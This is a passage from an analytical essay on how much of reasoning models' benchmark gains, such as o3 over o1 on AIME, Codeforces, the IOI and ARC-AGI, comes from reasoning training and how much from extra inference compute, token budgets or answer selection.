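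The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same problem. Skywork's multimodal reasoning model scored 68.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, when thinking was off, 61.6% with a budget of 1,024 tokens, 72.3% with 4,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. An evaluator could use either of the two lowest scores as the short end of the line, and the 7.3-point difference between them is larger than Ord's equal-length gain on two of the three tests. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models scored higher on GPQA when prompted in a particular way to reason at intermediate length than when their reasoning was truncated, so a curve made by truncation does not show the best a model can do at each length.

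Turning thinking on or off can also change more than the reasoning length. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that the switch also changes the fixed text around the prompt in the models it tested, so it bases its claims about the amount of thinking only on runs with different token limits. Ord's lines include a result with thinking off, which could introduce a similar error if Claude's switch also changes this text.

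Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture but no training on R1's solutions. The model trained on them did significantly better on AIME, programming and theorem proving, even when it skipped thinking. The two models did not use equal numbers of tokens, but the comparison shows that some of what the trained model learned was useful without a long chain of thought.

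### Apple's puzzles and their critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) is the best-known comparison of thinking and non-thinking models at equal token budgets. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It measures coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, so a non-thinking model could spend its budget on many short attempts.

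With the same number of tokens, the thinking and non-thinking models performed about equally well on MATH500, but the thinking models led on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. Harder problems could explain the growing gap, although people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. The older problems might also have appeared in the models' training data, which would have helped the non-thinking models keep up.

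To avoid this uncertainty, the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better with the same number of tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking models scored higher. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored close to zero whatever their token budget, and the thinking models began to write less.

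Critics focused on the hardest puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple researchers counted every answer to those versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised the same objection. The comment also argued that strict grading makes long answers almost certain to fail. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error is below 0.005%.

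In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They replied that the models failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the models typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves. These results weaken the claim that length alone caused the failures, though they don't show that the models lacked the ability to reason.

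The dispute hardly affects the easy and medium puzzles, where the comparison at equal tokens is most informative. Long reasoning gave no benefit on the easy puzzles but a clear lead on the medium ones. That lead would probably have been larger if each model had submitted a single answer, because coverage favours the non-thinking models by assuming a perfect way of choosing among their many attempts.

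However, neither pair isolates the effect of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same reasoning training with thinking on or off, so that comparison only tests two ways of using one model. R1 and V3 are different models, but V3 had already learned from an early version of R1.

When reasoning budgets aren't equal, the effect of turning thinking on can vary widely between models. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three AI systems attempted 149 puzzles with thinking on and off. Thinking raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other two systems' by 10 and 8. The 8-point gain hid larger changes in both directions, because with thinking on, that system solved 37 puzzles it had otherwise failed but failed 25 it had otherwise solved.

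### A pair that differs only in its training examples

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and then off. They then trained one set of small models on the long answers with reasoning and another on the short answers without it, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are the models' average scores on open-ended mathematics questions.

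| Training examples | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 17.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Long reasoning | 22.4 | 43.7 | 55.4 | 66.3 | 74.7 |

At equal size, reasoning added up to 21 points, and the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model beat the 14-billion-parameter model trained on short answers. But the reasoning models wrote roughly 7 to 15 times as many tokens. Among models that used the same number of operations per answer, a larger model with short answers usually scored as well or better. On open-ended questions, reasoning models with at least 7 billion parameters were competitive. On multiple-choice programming questions, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed ten times as much inference compute as a 7-billion-parameter model with short answers to reach a similar score.

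Extra inference compute can run a bigger model or generate a longer answer, and the longer answer is often the less effective use. The models tested were small and learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning at OpenAI's scale.

Boizard and colleagues tested whether reasoning examples improve short answers by training models on a mix of reasoning and short-answer examples, with reasoning making up 25% to 50% of the total. These models did substantially better on mathematics than those trained only on short answers, yet still wrote briefly. This is good evidence that training on reasoning can improve a model even when its answers don't get longer.

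### When training and length only work together

Ord attributes the 45-point gain on the mock AIME to longer reasoning. But 3.5 Sonnet might not have been able to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, in which case most of the gain depended on both training and longer reasoning.

A commenter on Ord's *How well does RL scale* raised a version of this objection, asking whether xAI's Grok 4, without its reinforcement learning but with 100 times as much inference compute, would match the finished model. A model might level off at a low score however long it ran, and training could raise that ceiling. Ord replied that training had "unlocked" the productive use of longer chains of thought, and that most of its benefit came from this. His point was that getting this benefit still takes extra inference compute for every answer.

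Epoch AI takes a similar position in its 2026 response to Ord. It agrees that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues' results fit this view, since at large budgets the newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. However, those models differed in more than their reasoning training, so the results do not isolate its effect.

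The table below shows the disagreement by listing mock AIME gains for the four possible combinations, in points above 3.5 Sonnet's score.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0 | unknown |
| After reasoning training | 4 | 49 |

Ord's method moves down the first column and then across the bottom row, which attributes 4 points to training and 45 to length. Moving across the top row first and then down would be equally valid, but nobody has measured the top right cell, which is 3.5 Sonnet's score with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens added 4 points, as much as GPT-4o gained on the real AIME from a vote over 64 attempts, this order would attribute 45 points to training and 4 to length.

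| Change counted first | Points for training | Points for longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 45 |
| Longer reasoning | 45 | 4 |

In this case, training and length each add 4 points alone, and the remaining 41 appear only when both are present. Averaging the two orders would give each 24.5 points, but that split is a convention and doesn't show what caused the joint gain. If 3.5 Sonnet had instead gained 20 points from the extra tokens, only 25 points would require both changes, and counting length first would give 20 points to length and 29 to training.

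Which order to use depends on the question. Someone forecasting the cost of running a trained model should count training first, as Ord did, because the company pays for training once but for reasoning length every time the model runs. Someone asking whether users could have got the same scores from the old model by spending more should count length first. The missing cell matters most here. The closest available evidence, from votes by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, suggests that the old model would have gained little on competition mathematics.

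## Comparing o1 with o3 at equal cost

o1 and o3 both learned to reason at length, unlike GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an evaluator can run each with small and large amounts of inference compute and compare the results directly.

### Reading a cost-performance frontier

A cost-performance frontier shows the best score a model reaches at each level of spending per question. An evaluator draws one by running the model at several effort settings, plotting each score against its cost, and dropping any setting that costs more than another without scoring higher. The same method can rank many models. Princeton's HAL leaderboard marks the models with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost on each test. Its page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* places o3 on the frontier for two of nine tests.

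Two curves are comparable only where they overlap in cost. These invented scores show why.

| Cost per question | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 30 | not run |
| $0.10 | 45 | 55 |
| $1 | 60 | 70 |
| $10 | not run | 85 |

The newer model's best score is 25 points higher than the older model's. When both models are run at ten cents or at a dollar, the newer one leads by only 10 points. The other 15 come from spending ten times as much on it. The older model gains 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost, so it would need about 4.6 times as much money to match the newer one. If the evaluator had run the older model only at one cent and the newer one only at ten dollars, the gap would have been 55 points, and nobody could have told how much of it came from the better model.

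### OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it published charts of cost against performance for o1 and o3 on AIME and GPQA. OpenAI wrote that o3's cost-performance frontier on AIME 2025 "strictly improves over o1", meaning that o3 scored higher at every cost the two curves share. It also reported that o3 did better than o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost, and that o3's performance kept climbing with more thinking time.

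If these claims are right, more inference compute cannot be the only cause of o3's higher scores. But OpenAI also reported tenfold increases in both training and reasoning, which suggests that o3's best results also use more inference compute. The text of the announcement doesn't give the size of the gap at equal cost or the number of tokens used for each data point, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the gain came from each source.

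Measuring cost in dollars also mixes price differences into the comparison. At launch, o1's output cost $60 per million tokens and o3's cost $40, so the same budget bought 1.5 times as many tokens from o3. If OpenAI calculated costs from list prices, o3's curve would have looked better than o1's even if the two models had scored the same with the same number of tokens. After o3's price cut in June 2025, the same budget bought 7.5 times as many tokens from o3 as from o1. A lower price may reflect a real improvement, such as a smaller or more efficient model, but it doesn't show that o3 scores higher with the same number of tokens.

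Some published scores give a rough idea of the gap. In OpenAI's tests from June 2025, o3 at medium effort solved 90% of AIME 2024 and 81% of GPQA Diamond on the first try, while o1-pro, which is o1 with extra compute, scored 86% and 79%. Those leads are small enough to be due to chance, but o3 reached at least similar accuracy at a far lower price per token than o1-pro, whose output cost $600 per million tokens. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The Decoder put o3's lead over o1 on those puzzles at about 20 percent.

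OpenAI reported that its small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in mathematics, programming and science when set to medium effort. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), a benchmark of analogical and mathematical reasoning, compared the two on 100 examples at each of three difficulty levels. o1 scored 88%, 86% and 86%, and o3-mini scored 86.6%, 84% and 81%. With so few examples, differences of this size could be due to chance. o3-mini cost about a fourteenth as much per token, though the saving on each question also depends on how many tokens each model generated.

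### o1-mini and o3-mini at the same length

Comparing the models by tokens avoids the problem of prices. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) asked whether o3-mini beat the older o1-mini by writing longer chains of thought. They gave both models the 4,428 olympiad problems in Omni-MATH with the same short prompt, and ran o3-mini at medium and high effort.

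o1-mini solved between 40% and 60% of the problems in every branch of mathematics. o3-mini at medium effort solved at least 50% in every branch, and high effort added about 4 points on average. GPT-4o solved 20% to 30%, mostly with answers of 200 to 1,000 tokens. Ballon and colleagues give no overall figure for o1-mini, but *Omni-MATH* (2024), which introduced the test, reports 60.5%.

On the problems that each model solved, o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort used almost the same number of reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning explains almost none of o3-mini's gain over o1-mini at that setting. At high effort, o3-mini used slightly more than twice as many tokens, including on problems it could already solve at medium effort, and more than 50,000 on some problems.

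Ballon and colleagues also fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of being right to the number of reasoning tokens it wrote. For o1-mini, the fitted chance is

1 / (1 + e^−(1.19 − 0.000185 × tokens)).

Putting token counts into the three curves gives these estimates.

| Reasoning tokens written | o1-mini | o3-mini, medium effort | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 69% | 78% | 85% |
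| 5,000 | 57% | 71% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 57% | 78% |

Accuracy falls down every column, but this doesn't mean that more reasoning does harm, because models also write more on harder problems, as Balachandran and colleagues found on Omni-MATH too. After Ballon and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and subject, accuracy was still lower for each additional 1,000 tokens, by 3.2 points for o1-mini, 2.0 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.8 for o3-mini at high effort. They suggest that models may reason longest on problems they can't solve, or that longer chains may have more chances to go wrong. Their four difficulty levels are broad, so differences in difficulty within each level could also explain part of the drop.

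The table also shows that comparing at equal tokens can mislead. The last two columns describe the same model at medium and high effort, yet at 5,000 tokens high effort seems to be 12 points better. A 5,000-token answer at high effort usually belongs to an easier problem. High effort roughly doubles the length, so it is fairer to compare 10,000 tokens at high effort with 5,000 at medium, which shrinks the lead to 7 points. Comparing o1-mini with o3-mini at medium effort avoids this problem, because they wrote similar amounts. Their gap widens from 9 points at 2,000 tokens to 23 at 10,000, so o3-mini's advantage was largest on the problems that took the most reasoning.

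The grading adds some uncertainty because a small model, Omni-Judge, marked the answers, and its marks match GPT-4o's about 92% of the time. If o1-mini and o3-mini differ in size, they may also use different amounts of compute for the same number of tokens. In OpenAI's test with users, o3-mini answered in 7.7 seconds on average and o1-mini in 10.2. These times don't suggest that o3-mini is larger and slower, although the hardware could also explain the difference.

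### Codeforces ratings and their budgets

Competitive programming is the best-documented comparison of o3 with o1. Codeforces rates contestants much as chess federations do, and a contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead in about ten contests out of eleven. OpenAI published ratings for its models in September 2024 and added to them in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Every system could submit ten programs per problem and got credit if any passed. o1-ioi is the version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming to compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics.

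| System | How it chose its submissions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no special selection | 808 |
| o1-preview | no special selection | 1,258 |
| o1 | no special selection | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi | no special selection | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi | discarded programs that failed the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi | full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3, early checkpoint | a learned scorer chose from 1,162 programs | 2,724 |

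The o1-ioi rows show the effects of training and selection separately. Extra training raised the rating by 134 points, and selection then added 407 with the model unchanged. Most of the 407 points came from a simple filter that ran each program on the example tests printed with the problem and discarded any that failed.

o3's rating is 1,051 points above o1's, but the two systems did not have the same budget. The paper's main text emphasises that o3 needs no selection strategy designed by people. Its appendix explains that o3 still generated 1,162 programs per problem, a number OpenAI had not given in its December 2024 livestream, and that a learned scorer ranked them.

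The appendix also lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each problem, which is enough to calculate the effect of the budget. These are the totals across its 102 problems.

| Rule | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One program, average | 46 | 45% |
| Ten programs at random, average | 62 | 61% |
| Ten programs that the scorer chose from 1,162 | 73 | 72% |
| At least one of the 1,162 programs correct | 79 | 77% |

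Generating 116 times as many programs and ranking them let o3 solve 11 more problems than ten random submissions would have. The scorer failed to select a correct program on only 6 of the 79 problems where o3 had generated one. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scorer ranked one of them first. Ten random picks would have included a correct program only 5% of the time.

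OpenAI did not publish a rating for o3 with ten unranked programs, which would be comparable to o1's 1,673. If selection raised o3's rating as much as it raised o1-ioi's, o3 would score around 2,320 without it. Selection would then account for about 400 of the 1,051 points, leaving about 640 for a better model and longer reasoning. Selection may have helped o3 less, because o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check a faster one and so had already caught some of the errors that a filter would remove.

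Contest scores also reward speed, and a company with enough chips can run every attempt at once. To limit this advantage, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem with the same number of failed submissions. The rating therefore doesn't depend directly on how much hardware ran in parallel.

### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The olympiad results come closer to comparing the models themselves. The six problems are divided into subtasks and are worth 600 points in total. The best submission on each subtask counts, and human contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

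For o1-ioi, OpenAI built an elaborate procedure for choosing which programs to submit. It split each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 programs per subtask. The model also wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It then ranked the groups using a learned scorer and test results, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask. OpenAI tuned the ranking weights on problems from earlier years.

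For o3, OpenAI dropped most of this. The model read each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most reasoning to write.

| System | Submissions per problem | Selection | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | groups, tests and scorer | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | longest reasoning | 396 |

With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored almost twice as many points as o1-ioi while generating about a tenth as many attempts or fewer. Poor selection of which attempts to submit cannot explain the gap. o1-ioi scored 362 when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, enough to submit practically everything it had written. Even an ideal selector would therefore not have raised its 50-submission score much above 362, and o3 scored higher than that with 50 submissions.

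Longer attempts could still explain some of o3's lead. If each of its attempts was ten times as long as one of o1-ioi's, its 1,024 attempts would have used about as many tokens as 10,000 of o1-ioi's. But o1-ioi made 10,000 attempts for every subtask, so o3's total would probably still have been lower. Knowing the lengths, which OpenAI did not publish, would help. So would o3's score with 50 random submissions, which could be compared directly with o1-ioi's 156.

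Submitting the longest attempts can be consistent with Ballon and colleagues' finding that longer answers are more often wrong. Their result mostly compares different problems, whereas OpenAI was choosing among attempts at the same problem. The olympiad also doesn't penalize wrong submissions, though they can use up some of the 50 places, so it makes sense to favour attempts that may have tackled the hardest subtasks.

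This o3 was a later version than the one with the Codeforces rating, and OpenAI had trained it on more recent data. The olympiad took place after its training cutoff, and a search found none of the olympiad's problems in the training set.

### Ord's comparison of two slopes

In *How well does RL scale*, Ord compared the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one showing AIME accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord inferred from their logarithmic spacing that each covered a hundredfold increase. He added a chart from the o3 launch video that extends the training-compute line from o1 to o3.

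| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in compute for reasoning training therefore adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute for inference or 10,000 times as much for reasoning training.

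o3 had about ten times as much reasoning training as o1. By these slopes, that should be worth half of a tenfold increase in inference. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold increase is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. o1 should thus need about three times as many tokens to match o3, and Ord reports that OpenAI's chart of performance against tokens shows this.

The slopes also give a rough split of the gain from o1 to o3 between training and longer reasoning. If training and reasoning length both grew tenfold, training would add about 15 points and longer reasoning about 30, so two thirds of the gain would come from length. This estimate applies only where scores are far from 100%. o1 already scored 74% on AIME 2024, so it could not gain another 45 points there.

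Ord's figures show why extra reasoning training was still good value for OpenAI. If reasoning training rose from 1% to 10% of the compute used to train the base model, total training compute would grow by only 9%, while tripling the tokens would triple the cost of every answer. This advantage ends once reasoning training uses as much compute as the base model's training, because another tenfold increase would then multiply the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11.

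The training slope may overstate how much training improves scores when the chain of thought stays the same length. Reasoning training tends to lengthen chains of thought, so a model with more training may also have written more tokens per problem. In that case, some of the 15 points came from inference compute.

### Replies to Ord

Readers on the forum where Ord posted the essay questioned how far his slopes would generalise. A commenter named Peter argued that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, later training and test settings. He wrote that separating them would require fixed budgets and experiments that change one factor at a time over several generations. In the chart from the o3 launch, o3's results continue o1's line, whereas a much better base model should have lifted them above it. This partly addresses Peter's concern, but it is only one test, and several small changes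 could have cancelled out.

Peter also objected to treating inference compute as a permanent cost. A company can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model may reach the same answers with fewer tokens, so a gain that came from inference in one generation comes from training in the next. This weakens predictions about future costs that rely on the split for o1 and o3, though it would not change the split at release.

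MattJ, another commenter, questioned whether the training slope is a fixed property of reinforcement learning. He cited work by Khatri and colleagues in which simple methods levelled off while a more careful recipe kept improving predictably. If the slope depends on the recipe, OpenAI's charts describe the one it used for o1 and o3. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the possibility of a better method is no reason to expect one soon. Neither argument changes the estimate for o3 much, because Ord took that slope from OpenAI's training runs.

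A reader, Sharmake, suggested that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, the same amount of reasoning training would achieve more on a better base model, and the contributions of the training and the base model could not simply be added together.

### A newer base model and new tools

o3 may have started from a newer base model than o1, perhaps GPT-4.1, as Ho and Berg suggested. If so, reasoning training would account for less of o3's lead at equal cost. Inference compute still would not explain that lead, since o3 would perform better on the same budget.

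Tool use is harder to classify as either inference compute or a better model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web and run Python. Its claim about equal latency and cost concerns ChatGPT, where o3 had these tools. A model that runs a short program can avoid pages of arithmetic, so it uses fewer tokens even if its reasoning is no better. Running the program also takes computation that the token count doesn't include.

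One example that OpenAI (2025) published with the release shows both effects. The task was to construct a polynomial of degree 19 with several unusual properties and calculate its value at 19. o3 answered correctly in 55 seconds, using Python to calculate the final 25-digit number. o1 took 79 seconds, showed no use of tools, and gave a polynomial that lacks one of the required properties. Python saved o3 a long calculation, but the difficult step was recognising a known family of polynomials that fits, which o3 did in its chain of thought. OpenAI selected this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

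On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave every model five tries at producing a patch and used no special selection, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. However, the two models may have had different tools. OpenAI chose Agentless, a public scaffold, because o1-preview had not learned to run code or edit files, and it did not specify o3's scaffold. The difference in tools is smaller in competitive programming, since o1 could also run and test its own code. Tools are even less likely to explain the gap between o1-mini and o3-mini on Omni-MATH, where Ballon and colleagues sent both models only a plain prompt.

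## Taking apart o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI

o3-preview's best-known result is its 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published the number of attempts and tokens for each of its runs. From these one can calculate that extra attempts added about 12 points. The other 71 points are harder to divide, because OpenAI changed the model, the amount of reasoning and the training data between GPT-4o and o3-preview.

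### The puzzles and the test sets

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a transcript of the o3 launch event, includes a puzzle in which the solver counts the coloured squares inside each yellow square and draws a border to match.

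The first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 easy public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It has not published those puzzles, but they could leak because it sends them to a company's servers whenever it tests a model. The sets may also differ in difficulty, so the scores below come from the semi-private set unless stated otherwise.

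Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and the foundation offered a grand prize for a system that reached 85%. A solver may submit two answers for each test grid, but a system can make any number of attempts before choosing those two.

### More attempts of the same length

ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 6 attempts per puzzle and with 1,024, two settings that OpenAI had chosen.

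| Test set | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private puzzles | 6 | 33.5 million | 55,800 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private puzzles | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 55,700 | 87.5% |
| 400 public puzzles | 6 | 111 million | 46,300 | 82.8% |
| 400 public puzzles | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,200 | 91.5% |

On the semi-private puzzles, an attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens in total because it made more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result differently at the launch, when he spoke of asking o3 "to think longer". Ord (2025) calculated that 1,024 attempts came to about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

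The extra attempts added 11.8 points, about half of what the smaller run had missed. They increased compute 170-fold, so the gain was about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the public puzzles, the gain was 8.7 points, or 3.9 per tenfold increase in attempts. Token counts for that set rose only 86-fold, which gives 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

With only 100 puzzles, chance noticeably affects the scores. The standard error is about 4.3 points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score. The standard error of the 11.8-point gain would be 5.4 points if the two runs had used different puzzles, but they used the same ones, so it is probably smaller. The public set is four times as large and also shows a clear gain, so the benefit of extra attempts is very unlikely to be luck, though its exact size is uncertain.

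ARC Prize did not publish the rule that turned 1,024 attempts into two answers. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI told the testers to set a number of samples as well as the reasoning effort. The article describes such sampling as a loop that ends in a vote or another form of consensus.

A vote could produce a gain like this. Suppose one attempt in five gives the correct grid and no two wrong grids are alike. With 6 attempts, the correct grid has a 34% chance of appearing at least twice, which wins the vote. It has another 39% chance of appearing exactly once, in which case it has a one-in-three chance of being among the two submitted answers. Overall, the system solves the puzzle about 48% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, the correct grid appears about 205 times and practically always wins.

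A commenter on the forum post *o3* drew the same conclusion about the real runs. If o3-preview used a vote, a single attempt was probably unlikely to be correct on the puzzles it solved only with 1,024 attempts, and the larger budget made those rare successes reliable. Since two answers were allowed, extra attempts could not help where two or more wrong grids were each more common than the correct one. This may be why o3-preview still failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize calls the failed puzzles straightforward for people.

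### From GPT-4o to six attempts by o3-preview

The larger run accounts for the last 11.8 points, but even the smaller run used far more inference compute than any published run of o1. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (ARC Prize, 2025) gives token counts for o1, but its o1 scores differ from those on the launch chart that Willison recorded.

| System | Tokens per puzzle | Score on the launch chart | Score in the January 2025 article |
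|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 25% | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 32% | 35% |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 335,000 | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 57 million | 87.5% | 87.5% |

o1's gain over GPT-4o, which scored 5%, combines the effects of reasoning training and much longer answers. GPT-4o's token count is not public, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and GPT-4o took 0.3. o1-preview scored 18%, while the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in 0.3 minutes per puzzle, and a 4-point difference on 100 puzzles could easily be chance. GPT-4o was therefore a weak baseline on this test, and some of o1's lead over it may come from a better base model.

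o3-preview's smaller run used 15 times as many tokens as o1 at high effort. Each attempt was about 2.5 times as long, and there were six of them. o1's own results give a rough idea of what 15 times as many tokens might be worth. As o1's token count tripled, its score rose by 7 points on the launch chart and by 14.5 in the January article. Those are slopes of 14 and 29 points per tenfold increase.

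If o1 had continued along these lines, it would have scored 49% or 69% with 335,000 tokens, and o3-preview's lead at equal tokens would be 27 or 6 points. The uncertainty is large because each slope depends on a few scores that could each be off by 4 or 5 points. The closest real result is a score of about 50% for o1-pro, which Interconnects quotes from ARC Prize's Mike Knoop. It suggests that o1 also gained a lot from extra compute, but it can't be placed on either line without a token count.

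o3-preview may have used more compute than o1 even when both generated the same number of tokens. Interconnects suspected that its base model was two to five times as large as o1's. If so, each token took more compute, and part of o3-preview's lead at equal tokens came from that extra compute.

A sharp rise on this test could also come from a fairly narrow improvement. Models receive the grids as text. Mike Bober-Irizar, quoted by thezvi, found that language models do much worse on larger grids, while people do not. When he tested o1-mini on enlarged versions of the puzzles, it solved 80% fewer, although the solutions were the same. He considered o3 the first model that could reliably handle grids of the usual size. If he is right, many puzzles may have become solvable at once because o3-preview could keep track of the cells, even if its reasoning about the rules had improved less.

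### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The set exists to teach solvers the format and basic concepts, so using it was legitimate. But OpenAI had not tuned o1 for the benchmark in this way, and ARC Prize could not test a version of o3-preview that lacked this training.

OpenAI's staff played down the effect. Rythm Garg said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data, that OpenAI had done no further fine-tuning for them, and that the team wasn't thinking about ARC when it trained o3. At the launch, one presenter called ARC-AGI a benchmark "we've been targeting", and another quickly added that they had done nothing specific for it.

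Other systems show that training on ARC-like puzzles can be very effective. In the 2024 competition, the ARChitects team scored 53.5% on the private set with a model of only 8 billion parameters. It used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on each new puzzle's own examples before it answers. The entry used the equivalent of about $10 of compute. Chollet and colleagues report that no language model that answered directly without such adjustment had scored above 11%. However, the teams behind these systems relied heavily on additional puzzles, and one public collection contains 400,000. OpenAI's 300 puzzles may have had a much smaller effect.

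o3-preview's scores show no sign that it had memorised public puzzles. It scored 7 points higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private one with 6 attempts, and 4 points higher with 1,024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 7-point difference and GPT-4o a 4-point one. This check would not reveal a more general benefit, such as greater familiarity with coloured grids, because that would raise both scores.

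### The released o3

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, so this version's scores give some idea of what the model could do without such training. Some indirect exposure is likely because many of the puzzles are public. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. The medium run returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, so a complete run would have scored between 53% and 60%.

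At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The 37 puzzles were not a random sample, so this figure can't be compared directly with o3-preview's similar scores. Answers that came back early were more often correct, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models with less compute had failed. The score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to 93%, if every one was right. The run therefore cannot show whether high effort was better than low.

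When ARC Prize later obtained usable results at high effort, o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, well below the 82% from the incomplete run. o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle, so spending eight times as much brought no measurable improvement.

These results allow a rough comparison with o1 at equal tokens. The later article probably used o3's reduced price of $8 per million tokens, since it lists a lower cost for high effort on the newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than ARC Prize reported for medium effort in April. At that price, $0.50 buys at most 62,500 tokens. Extending o1's two lines to 62,500 tokens gives 38% or 48%, so the released o3 leads by roughly 13 to 22 points, or more if it used fewer tokens. This is better evidence of an improved model than o3-preview's score, because the lines are extended to only about three times the tokens in o1's longest runs and the released o3 wasn't trained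 directly on the benchmark.

The released o3 at high effort still scored 15 points lower than o3-preview with six attempts. That gap combines the effects of o3-preview's direct training on ARC puzzles, its use of at least five times as many tokens, and any other differences between the models. If o3-preview was at least as good as the released model in other respects, the direct training added no more than about 15 points.

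### GPT-4o with thousands of programs

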